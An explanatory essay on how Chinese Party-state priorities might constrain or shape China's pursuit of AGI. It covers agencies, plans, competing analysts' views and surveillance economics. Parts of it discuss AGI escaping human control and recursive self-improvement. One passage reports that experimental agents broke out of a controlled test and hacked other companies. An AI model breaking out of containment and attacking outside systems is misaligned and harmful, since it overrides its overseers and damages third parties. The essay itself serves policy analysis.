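# Political constraints on Chinese pursuit of artificial general intelligence

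## How the Party-state directs AI, and what it would mean for politics to hold it back

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The leading American AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing it, and US politicians and executives often describe a race with China to build it first.

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949 and allows no rival to its rule. It directs the government so closely that scholars speak of a single Party-state. Its leaders want the economic growth and national power that advanced AI could bring. They also want social stability, full employment, and control over what people read and hear, over AI systems, and over the firms that build them. Some of these aims could slow China's pursuit of AGI, and analysts disagree about how much they do.

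### Who decides

Authority over AI runs from the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of top Party leaders around Xi Jinping, to the State Council, China's cabinet, and then to ministries and commissions. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mapped this system in mid-2026 in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He notes that the State Council has issued the major development plans, while the ministries and commissions have issued almost all of the regulations. The Party holds the real power, either through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state bodies, although the organisation chart doesn't fully show this.

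Two agencies in that lower tier rank slightly above the rest on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator. It began by policing internet content and later wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated material. It also runs the filing system, which requires a company to register a public chatbot and submit a safety assessment before launching it in China. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs.

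The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the ministries, a role it took on after ChatGPT appeared. It also has a large say over data centres and computing power. Vice Premier He Lifeng used to run the NDRC, and Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, oversees the agency as part of his State Council portfolio. Ding also chairs the Party's commission on science and technology. In October 2026 he discussed the development and governance of AI with the advisory board of a Beijing business school, which includes Apple's Tim Cook, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Policy isn't made at such meetings, but this one shows how senior the officials handling AI are.

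Several ministries have narrower roles:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signs the CAC's AI rules and does much of the technical work behind them. One of its vice ministers put the number of key AI standards that China has drawn up at nearly 200, as Yan (2026), in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, reported.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology probably wrote the national AI plan of 2017. It now mostly advises the leadership on where the science is heading and funds large projects.
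- The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, the labour ministry, has promised policy on what AI does to employment.
- The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, has a part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Its minister, Chen Yixin, recently called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

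The balance among these bodies has shifted over time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes control and growth as competing aims that have shaped Chinese AI policy since 2017. The science ministry led until early 2020, while the leadership wanted rapid development and regulated little. The CAC then dominated until late 2022, while control came first, and the NDRC has shared the lead since. The leading agency is therefore a rough guide to the leadership's top priority at the time.

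It is only a rough guide, because outsiders see little of how these bodies bargain. The leadership never publicly announced the NDRC's coordinating role, and Sheehan could not confirm how, or how well, it works. Phrases like "Beijing wants" are shorthand for the outcome of arguments between agencies with different jobs. The agency that wants faster adoption is often not the one that approves the product.

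### The companies

Private firms build nearly all the leading models, and none of these bodies builds any. The firms include the e-commerce and cloud giant Alibaba and younger companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax. The state steers them mostly with money. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan, argues that officials make the choices they favour the cheapest, rather than telling firms which models to build or which chips to adopt. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the government had finalised the plan, because large public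 contracts now require that compatibility in practice.

Another contributor to the forum, Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the government now gives leading companies more freedom on state-funded projects, including the choice of technical route. He reads this as an admission that too many Chinese discoveries stay in universities. Any effect politics has on the pace of Chinese AI therefore comes largely through changes in what a few companies decide to train and release.

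### What the government says it is aiming for

In August 2025 the State Council issued AI Plus, its plan to spread AI through the economy, government and daily life. The plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Its two numerical targets are for uptake of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan also aims for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

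People often quote those percentages loosely. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026), for instance, describes them as rates of AI adoption across key sectors, which is a more demanding goal than the one in the text. On a plain reading of the text, strong sales of AI-equipped phones would move China towards 70 percent even if few factories or hospitals had changed how they work. Neither target measures how capable the best Chinese model is.

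The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026 and running to 2030, is broader. In a DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. According to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, the subjects include national clusters of data centres, a study of "ultra-large" ones, cheaper computing for small firms, better chips, AI agents, and robots. The government stresses self-reliance throughout, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since the previous plan was drafted. The government also promises stronger systems for registering algorithms and assessing their security, so it wants to control AI as well as develop it quickly.

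The 15th Five-Year Plan has one line on AGI, which encourages exploring "development pathways toward general-purpose AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, stresses how little the line amounts to. The government's annual work report, released at the same time, doesn't mention AGI, and Costigan infers from the contrast that officials see it as a worthwhile but distant goal for researchers. She adds that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally means "general-purpose AI" and emphasizes breadth of use, while American definitions emphasize human-like intelligence. But the term is also the ordinary Chinese translation of AGI, so the wording alone doesn't show which meaning the drafters intended.

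### Where Chinese models stand

Chinese models are close behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked among the strongest open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter), but it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on another composite index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

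The gap between Chinese and American models varies a good deal by task. In July, British and American government testers measured models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

A seven-month gap is small enough for politics to matter, since a rule that delayed Chinese developers by two months would account for more than a quarter of it. But American limits on chip exports could produce the same lag even if the Party did nothing to slow developers, so the size of the gap is not evidence of its cause.

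### Why the Party worries about stability

Many analysts attribute the Party's caution to its reliance on performance legitimacy. Scanlon, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes this as an unspoken bargain: people put up with the Party's monopoly on power as long as their lives keep getting better and they have chances to get ahead. For decades the Party could point to rapid growth, with GDP per person increasing 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, according to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. Nobody ever agreed to such a bargain, and it is hard to test whether people would withdraw their consent if incomes stopped rising. But China's leaders behave as though they might, and that is what matters for policy.

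The leadership also fears collective action, meaning protests, strikes and campaigns that spread online. Because the government faces no competitive elections, organised discontent is the main way the public could threaten it. In late 2022, with growth down to about 3 percent, crowds in Chinese cities joined the white paper protests against pandemic lockdowns. Singer and Sheehan argue that the protests exposed cracks in social stability and made economic recovery more urgent for the leadership.

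The same fear makes officials attentive to small complaints. Scanlon cites field experiments in which local governments answered 36 percent of citizens' queries in China and 22 percent in the United States. But answering a query takes little effort, so a high response rate is weak evidence that officials would give up something they badly want.

The Party's performance legitimacy depends on growth and jobs, which gives it reasons both to push AI and to restrain it. China's leaders look to AI for growth because the working-age population is shrinking and the property market has been in crisis for years, but AI could also take away jobs.

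Four of the Party's priorities could plausibly slow AI down:

- **Information.** The Party restricts what chatbots may tell people, and which foreign websites, data and tools people in China can reach.
- **Jobs.** It wants to avoid mass unemployment.
- **Firms.** It wants private companies to remain responsive to its wishes.
- **AI systems.** It wants the systems themselves to stay under human control.

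### Racing, and being held back

China is obviously in a race if "race" means any competition in technology. It is more useful to say that a government or company is racing to AGI if it puts speed towards AGI ahead of its competing goals. By this definition, a government could spend heavily on AGI research and still not be racing, if it held back any research that threatened jobs or censorship.

Outsiders cannot observe such priorities directly, so they look for signs. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, before the new five-year plan, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke asked whether the leadership had made AGI a national target and whether it had launched anything like the Manhattan Project to build it. These are reasonable signs to look for in a state, but they would not reveal a company racing to build AGI on its own initiative. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly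 that he hopes to create AGI.

It also matters whether a political rule affects frontier development or deployment. Frontier development is researching and training the most capable models. Deployment is releasing a model to users or installing it in workplaces and public services. A constraint on either one is binding if removing it would change what developers do.

A rule can delay the deployment of AI without slowing frontier development. In a hypothetical case, a lab finishes training a model in January, but a filing rule keeps the chatbot off the market until March. The lab starts its next training run in April, with the chips, data and budget it had always planned to use. Without the rule, users would get the chatbot two months earlier, but the April run would be the same.

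The second half of that answer would reverse if the lab needed two months of sales to pay for the April run, if it needed its users' conversations as training data, or if the engineers who prepared the filing would otherwise have been designing the next model. In any of these cases, the delay would also slow the lab's frontier work. Finding out whether one of them applies requires facts about the company's money, staff and data that are not in the text of a regulation.

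Whether a political limit holds a lab back also depends on the lab's other limits. Suppose a lab owns enough chips for one large training run a year, and officials forbid it to do more than two. The ban has no effect today, but it would if the lab could buy enough chips for three. If officials had instead set the limit at one run, removing only the ban or only the chip shortage would change nothing, so someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

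Some constraints are unwritten. Sun observes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese firms fall in line with national priorities before anyone formally requires it, because misreading the government's direction hurts them. A lab might drop a project that no rule forbids and leave no record of the decision. Researchers also cannot observe how Chinese AI would have developed over the past few years under a different government. The available evidence is therefore indirect: what developers did when officials tightened or relaxed a rule, how models subject to the rule compare with models outside it, and what developers say is slowing them down.

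## The view that Party priorities keep China out of an AGI race

Some people think the Party will keep China out of an AGI race because it wants to stay in power and will not let anyone build a machine that could replace it. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, has made this argument repeatedly. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task) until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled and the public wants it. In CNBC's December 2024 report *China's AI balancing act*, he said that Beijing would have "an incentive to not build" AGI even without an American rival, because it wants to stay in control.

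In *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 debate from The Cognitive Revolution, Tegmark distinguished two AI races. He expects China to run at full speed in the race for economic and military dominance through AI tools that people can control. But he thinks Beijing will forbid its companies to enter the race to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

Written out in steps, the argument is:

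1. The Party puts its own rule above every other aim.
2. AGI would threaten that rule. It could escape human control, make the company that built it too powerful, spread ideas the Party hasn't approved, or put so many people out of work that they turn against the government.
3. China's leaders can see this coming in time to act.
4. They have the means to stop Chinese developers.
5. Therefore, China will not race to AGI.

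Tegmark relies almost entirely on the danger of losing control of AGI. The other dangers broaden the argument, because even an AGI that obeyed its owners could eliminate millions of jobs or turn a company into a rival to the Party.

### Musk's warning to Chinese officials

Tegmark supports his case with a story he heard from Elon Musk. He told CNBC that Musk had warned senior Chinese officials in early 2023 that if someone built AGI, the AI, not the Party, would run China. According to Tegmark, the officials reacted strongly, some of them had never considered the idea, and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

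Musk told part of this story himself in July 2023, when he described the warning to two members of Congress and said it seemed to resonate, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," he said. Fortune (2023) reported that he mentioned the conversations again at a Senate meeting on AI that September. But these accounts all come from Musk, who wanted governments to regulate AI and whose car company depends heavily on its Shanghai factory. CNBC contacted China's foreign ministry and Tesla about the story, and its report includes no reply from either.

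The part about regulation is wrong. Musk was in China from 30 May to 1 June, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023), which reconstructed the visit from official statements and social media. The CAC had already published its draft rules on generative AI in April, according to a timeline by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. It issued the final version in July. A few days after the trip, Musk said officials had told him about their plans for new AI regulation, as The Malaysian Insight's *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI* (2023) reported. The CAC had regulated AI even before the April draft, with rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

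Without the regulation, the only evidence left is Musk's impression that some officials looked worried, which is very weak evidence about what the leadership would do. Mike Gallagher, one of the congressmen on the July call, doubted that China would slow its AI work even if the officials took the warning seriously. Musk's own behaviour supports Gallagher's point. On the day of the call he launched an AI company, xAI, explaining that he would pause advanced AI if he could but that this didn't seem realistic.

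### The missing state project

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in The Wire China, offer better evidence. They looked for a Chinese AGI project and found neither a national target nor anything like a Manhattan Project. They argued that Beijing mainly wants AI to help the economy move beyond low-cost exports, which requires factories and offices to use it.

In April 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the evidence as a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic. The believer cites a spring 2023 Politburo meeting where top leaders first used the Chinese term for AGI. The sceptic answers that a couple of months later the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, explained the term as AI that can do several kinds of task. The industry ministry then included AGI in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. The projects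 in that round called for data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The believer replies that the heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all talk about building AGI, and that the Bank of China has promised the AI industry one trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. The sceptic points out that the bank's money is also meant for robotics, new materials and other fields. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case about the government stronger, finding "no moonshot AGI project, no centralized push".

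More recent work agrees. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and don't think China is obviously behaving in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The Brookings commentary *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese companies competing to make models cheaper, attract more users, and put models into cars, phones and robots.

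These applications suit the Party because they produce visible economic results and officials can regulate them one product at a time. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". Diplomats have reasons to say such things whatever the policy is, but China's spending looks consistent with his statement.

A search for something like the Manhattan Project could still miss a less visible effort. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) found in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring routes to AGI other than large language models, including embodied AI. Such research might never need a giant cluster of chips. The funding shows that the state is willing to pay for work on AGI, which counts against the view that the Party wants nothing to do with it. But funding exploratory research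 is a much weaker commitment than putting speed above other goals.

So the Chinese government probably isn't racing to build AGI, but it is much less clear that fear for its own rule is the reason. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's explanation is that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close. This fits badly with Tegmark's explanation, because leaders who think AGI is distant have little reason to fear it now.

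The two explanations also imply different Chinese responses to American progress. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists the beliefs that usually motivate a race, including the belief that another country is racing or soon will be. A sufficiently impressive American model could change Chinese leaders' minds and start them racing if they are holding back out of doubt, but it should make them more cautious if they are holding back out of fear.

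A shortage of chips is another possible explanation. ChinaTalk's believer says that Chinese companies would build huge clusters if American export controls let them buy the hardware. The sceptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them over many small clusters and left a lot of them underused. A government racing to build AGI could have concentrated those chips. China's government didn't, which is further evidence against a race, but the reason could be either doubt about AGI or fear of it.

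### Would the threat make leaders stop?

The premise that the Party puts its own rule first is the easiest to accept. Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School, in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, writes that the crisis of 1989 and the collapse of the Soviet Union taught Chinese leaders to deal with social grievances before they become political. But he also describes how the Party has since used technology to its advantage, building censorship into the internet from the start and now monitoring society in real time with cameras and commercial data. Leaders with this experience may well see AI as another tool to master. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, responding to Tegmark, told CNBC that people had also predicted the internet would threaten Party rule, and had been wrong.

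A party that cares most about its own survival must also consider what happens if it doesn't build AGI and the United States does. An older South China Morning Post column, *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, starts from the same fear as Tegmark but concludes the opposite, that Beijing has to compete because other countries are in the race, even if it might unleash something it can't control. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe a race is under way.

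Tegmark has said something similar. In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, he wrote that if the West races for AGI to gain an advantage over China, this "virtually guarantees" that China will do the same. The following month he told CNBC that the United States doesn't need to persuade China not to build AGI. These statements are hard to reconcile unless China's restraint depends on American restraint, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the numbered argument.

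Even if AGI would end Party rule, the models that come before it would still bring growth, military power and better surveillance, so the Party would have good reasons to develop them quickly. Doing so would require most of what AGI requires, including chips, power stations, data centres and experienced researchers. A government could therefore develop AI as fast as possible for years while intending to stop before reaching AGI, and until it stopped, its behaviour would look very much like racing.

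The Party could address most of the dangers in the argument without stopping research. It can keep a chatbot with unwelcome opinions off the market, and it can slow the introduction of AI that replaces workers. If a company became too powerful, the Party could take it over and keep the technology. Only the danger of losing control of AI gives the Party a reason to halt development, because a system can do damage before anyone releases it. In 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that experimental agents had broken out of a controlled test and hacked other companies, an incident Tegmark discussed in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*.

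Stopping just in time would also require leaders to know when that is. They have heard general warnings, such as the one China Daily published in February 2026 under the headline *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*, but they can't tell from such warnings which model would be dangerous. In the Cognitive Revolution debate, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said he expected that by about 2030 a system would outdo everyone at coding and speed up AI research without posing the risks that worry Tegmark. He argued that a ban on superintelligence would in practice mean forbidding a particular future model, such as GPT-7, and that someone would have to build a large part of that model to find out whether it was safe. Ball was talking about American law, but Chinese officials would face the same problem.

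Tegmark replies to Ball that regulators can require a company to show that it can control its system, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe, without having to define superintelligence. Such a test could fit into China's existing filing process. But Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) that China's existing rules concentrate on information control and data protection. He contrasted them with California's new law, which requires companies to plan for the possibility that an AI system exceeds human control.

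The argument is stronger on the Party's power and willingness to intervene. The Party already restrains profitable technology for political reasons. When Jack Ma's financial company Ant Group grew too powerful, regulators stopped its stock market listing and forced it to restructure, as The Diplomat (2024) recounts. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, ERNIE, in March 2023 but had to wait until August for permission to release it publicly. Tegmark also cites the recent crackdown on AI companions, and argues that Beijing has been stricter with its AI companies than Washington has been with American ones.

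This is good evidence that the Party will sometimes sacrifice profits or convenience. It is less persuasive about AGI, because the losses in these cases were mostly commercial. Blocking Ant's listing didn't risk giving the United States a decisive military advantage, but stopping China's best AI lab might. The ERNIE case also concerns a product's release, and Baidu could keep training models while it waited.

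### What the view predicts

If the Party is restrained by fear for its own rule, officials should at some point interrupt research at a leading lab, even one with plenty of chips and no plans to release its model. If politics affects only how AI is used, the lab should be able to keep training. Officials would be most likely to intervene over recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research to produce more capable AI, because people could quickly lose control of the process. So far, Chinese labs discuss the idea openly. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes a "closed loop" in which a system acts in the world, learns from the result and modifies its own model. He apparently doesn't expect to get into trouble for saying so. According to Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, Zhang also signed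 the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence.

Tegmark's view also predicts that China would not exploit an American pause in frontier development, because the Party's reason for holding back does not depend on the United States. A Party that expected to control AGI would see such a pause as an excellent opportunity to take the lead.

Finally, a government that feared AGI should welcome an enforceable international limit, because it would remove the danger of falling behind. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that China, in its position paper on global AI governance, endorses responsible development in general terms but warns against any framework that might contain its own progress. Beijing could be worried that a limit agreed now would lock in the American lead, so its response to a limit that bound both countries at the same level would be a better test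 of whether it fears AGI.

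## The view that the Party expects to have both AGI and control

Leaders who expected to control AGI would have much less reason to fear it. They could want it for growth and military power, and also to help them rule, since an obedient system could read everyone's messages and warn officials of trouble. Some analysts think China's leaders see AGI roughly this way. In their view, better AI strengthens the Party's control, which in turn makes it safer for the Party to allow better AI.

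### What the official documents show

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, makes the fullest case for this view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). He argues that the leadership treats frontier research and widespread use of AI as two halves of one strategy. Widespread use brings growth and legitimacy, while frontier research could give China an AGI that no foreign government can withhold. The state pays for computing centres and sets standards for safety and ethics, and companies build the models. Johnson expects that, if the strategy works, the Party will shape how AGI behaves at home and export it in that form. The existing rules on what chatbots may say are one means of shaping that behaviour.

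His main documents vary a good deal in how directly they support this:

| Document | Wording or content Johnson cites | AGI mentioned there? |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, 2017 | Mathematical theory for "data-driven general artificial intelligence" | Yes, as a research topic |
| Xi's speech to the Politburo, 2018 | Scientists should enter AI's "uncharted zones" | No |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | "Exploring new paths toward AGI" | Yes, as a goal |
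| Shanghai city notice, April 2025 | Subfields of AGI, including embodied and brain-inspired AI | Yes, as a goal |
| Xi's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | China should "win the advantage" in AI | No |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | General and industry-specific large models | No |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | AI agents, smart devices and an "intelligent economy" | No |

The cities are much more explicit about AGI than the national leadership. Johnson infers the leadership's position, writing that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed" AGI ambitions without using the term and calling the 2025 remarks a "tacit endorsement". But a leader who wanted only better factory software could have said the same things. The industry ministry's term "general large models" refers to models that can do many tasks, as ordinary chatbots do.

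Johnson leaves out the 2023 Politburo meeting at which top leaders used the Chinese term for AGI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026, published after his article, also supports his account. Its line on exploring pathways to general-purpose AI closely resembles the city of Beijing's wording from 2023, so the idea does seem to have spread from cities to national policy, as he describes. However, the line sets no target or date.

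Johnson has less evidence that the Party expects to control AGI. He points out that the industry ministry ordered work on detecting deepfakes and on new ethics rules, but these are precautions against present-day AI. Xi also called for "autonomous and controllable" AI hardware and software, but Chinese officials use that phrase for technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off, and it has little to do with whether people can control an AI.

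The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, has published a bolder claim with even less evidence, in The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024). An intelligence explosion is runaway recursive self-improvement, but none of the passages the article quotes concerns AI that improves itself. The article relies mostly on Xi's speeches and letters from 2024, including a letter to a technology expo about advances with a "profound impact" on the economy and civilisation.

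The body of the article suggests almost the opposite of its headline. It describes the Party's own controls as the biggest obstacle to China's success in AI, "a straitjacket it chooses to wear". The Party could loosen them, and Premier Li Qiang had called for a "relaxed environment" for the industry. So the documents show that the leaders want both rapid progress and political control, but not that they have a plan for controlling AGI or have thought much about whether they could.

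### Police contracts and innovation

Economists have produced better evidence that control and innovation can support each other. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition, which Chinese police use to identify people on camera. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They combined these with about three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

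They found that police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, the number of police contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both, so the economists also looked at unrest that depended on the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a prefecture has protests too, and it is unlikely to affect police budgets in any other way. This method gave a larger estimate, of 0.35 to 0.38. But it splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 random starting points was 0.24, so the lower figures are safer to use.

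The purchases also seem to have reduced later unrest. The economists measured how much protest-friendly weather raised unrest in different prefectures, because police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, which would distort a direct comparison. Where the police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition in the past, the weather's effect was a quarter smaller. Purchases by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result is probably not due to prefectures with more police purchases being richer or better run. The basic estimate is only weakly statistically significant, though it becomes firmer when the economists adjust for population.

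The suppliers benefited too. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of them were for commercial customers. Companies that win such contracts may simply be better or have better connections, so the economists compared them with companies that had won contracts from other public bodies in places with as much unrest. The police suppliers still produced almost ten more products. Adjusting for the size of the company and its contract cut the difference to about four, and in one of two versions made it statistically insignificant.

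A companion paper, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), attributes much of the benefit to access to data. In its model, a police contract gives a company resources it can reuse in commercial work, such as data and trained algorithms, but also uses up resources it can't reuse, such as its engineers' time. The contract could therefore raise or lower the company's commercial output.

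To find out, they compared police contracts from prefectures with many surveillance cameras per person and prefectures with few. Over three years, the contracts with more data led companies to develop about 1.9 more commercial products (20 percent) and 2.9 more government products (52 percent). A company might train an algorithm to follow a face from one street camera to the next, then adapt it to follow customers through a shop. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang suggested that companies don't have to choose between the two markets because the same algorithm works in both.

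These studies are strong evidence against the idea that autocracy always stifles innovation. But Beraja and colleagues don't claim that repression is the main source of China's AI innovation, and they describe the new products as mostly small inventions.

### From facial recognition to AGI

Facial recognition suits the state unusually well because the police own the street cameras and the identity records. They learn a lot about citizens, who learn almost nothing about the police. A general system, by contrast, helps whoever uses it. A censor could use it to search messages, but a protester could also use it to draft a leaflet or write software that gets around the censor.

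The Party has even less control when companies publish their models' weights, because no regulator can take a model back from someone who has downloaded it. In *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Nathan Gardels, editor of the magazine Noema, calls it a paradox that a closed society is spreading open models around the world. The Party could reserve the most powerful systems for approved users, but it would then give up some of the economic benefits it wants from AI.

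The data advantage also shrinks, because street video is ideal for training facial recognition but much less useful for a model that learns mainly from text and code. But Li Keqiang, then premier, said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80 percent of the data in China. Some of that data, such as medical or court records, might help companies train general models if the agencies shared it, but the two studies don't test this.

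Police contracts could even slow progress towards AGI by drawing engineers and money away from it. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that the contracts hurt other facial-recognition companies, but they had no data on other kinds of AI. In an early version of the companion paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI may "distort innovation" and crowd out other uses of resources.

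The state's demand has spread beyond facial recognition. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* summarises an ASPI report, *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), on how the Party uses large language models for repression. This use makes the security services potential customers for general models, which supports the view that control and capability go together. But a model can be good at finding forbidden posts without being near the frontier, so the contracts would bring AI labs some income without giving them much reason to build AGI.

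Tegmark could accept all of this. He doubts that anyone could control AGI, and facial recognition can't settle that.

### Whether control lets China move faster

Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, argues that open societies have no institution that can control advanced AI. In Gardels's account, American legislators are slow, the president dismisses the danger as a hoax, and people suspect that the companies' warnings are a ploy to keep out competitors. The Chinese Communist Party can impose controls on its own authority, and Gardels expects it to stop any superintelligent machine that threatens its rule.

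Gardels is writing about who can govern AI, but his premise also supports an argument about speed. A government that can quickly take a faulty product off the market, censor deepfakes and break up protests over lost jobs can risk letting companies introduce AI sooner. An open society might spend years arguing over each of these problems first.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) dispute the premise that AI makes order easy to impose. Any system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for treating someone as a risk. If officials set it low, they harass innocent people, who come to resent them, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents.

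Because opponents willing to act are rare, even an accurate surveillance system will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose the police scan a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that is 99 percent accurate. They will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but they will also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

China's pandemic controls had this problem. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their deposits. Anger at the controls built up until the white paper protests that November, and on 7 December Beijing abruptly dropped many of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". A government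 that handled AI the same way might introduce it quickly and then have to stop.

The *AI-tocracy* results are compatible with this. They mostly concern local unrest, and the data end in 2020. Facial recognition could help police contain a protest over one factory but be of little use when people in dozens of cities are angry about the same thing, as they might be if AI caused mass unemployment.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic, because at 99.99 percent accuracy the same scan would flag about 100 innocent people instead of 10,000. They argue more convincingly that such accuracy is hard to reach because people change their slang or leave their phones at home, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. Leaders who believed that AGI would overcome these problems would have another reason to want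 it.

Even if the Party can keep order with few resources, the direct benefit is faster deployment of AI. That could bring labs more money for frontier research, but they would still need chips.

### How to tell whether the view is right

Johnson predicted more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. AI Plus already had a target for agents and devices, so a national target for the capability of China's best models would be much better evidence for his view.

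The view also implies that the state will tighten its control over the leading labs while helping them go faster. As models approached AGI, officials might demand a say in how a lab trained its next model and also give it more chips. Leaders who feared AGI wouldn't supply the chips, and leaders who cared only about products wouldn't interfere in the training.

Researchers could also test this view by repeating the *AI-tocracy* study on companies that build language models, to see whether those that win police contracts go on to build better general models or only better surveillance products.

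Finally, if the Party expected to control AGI, it would at some point stop companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models but let them keep training new ones. In June 2025 the industry ministry was still encouraging open-source AI, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight.

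## The view that politics shapes how AI is used but not how fast the frontier moves

Politics may matter mostly after a lab has finished training a model, when officials decide what a chatbot may say, which products can go on sale and how freely employers may replace workers. On this view, the pace of frontier development depends instead on chips, money, talent and whether the people in charge believe AGI is near. A Chinese lab with twice as many chips would therefore train a better model under today's rules, but lifting the rules without adding chips would leave its models roughly the same.

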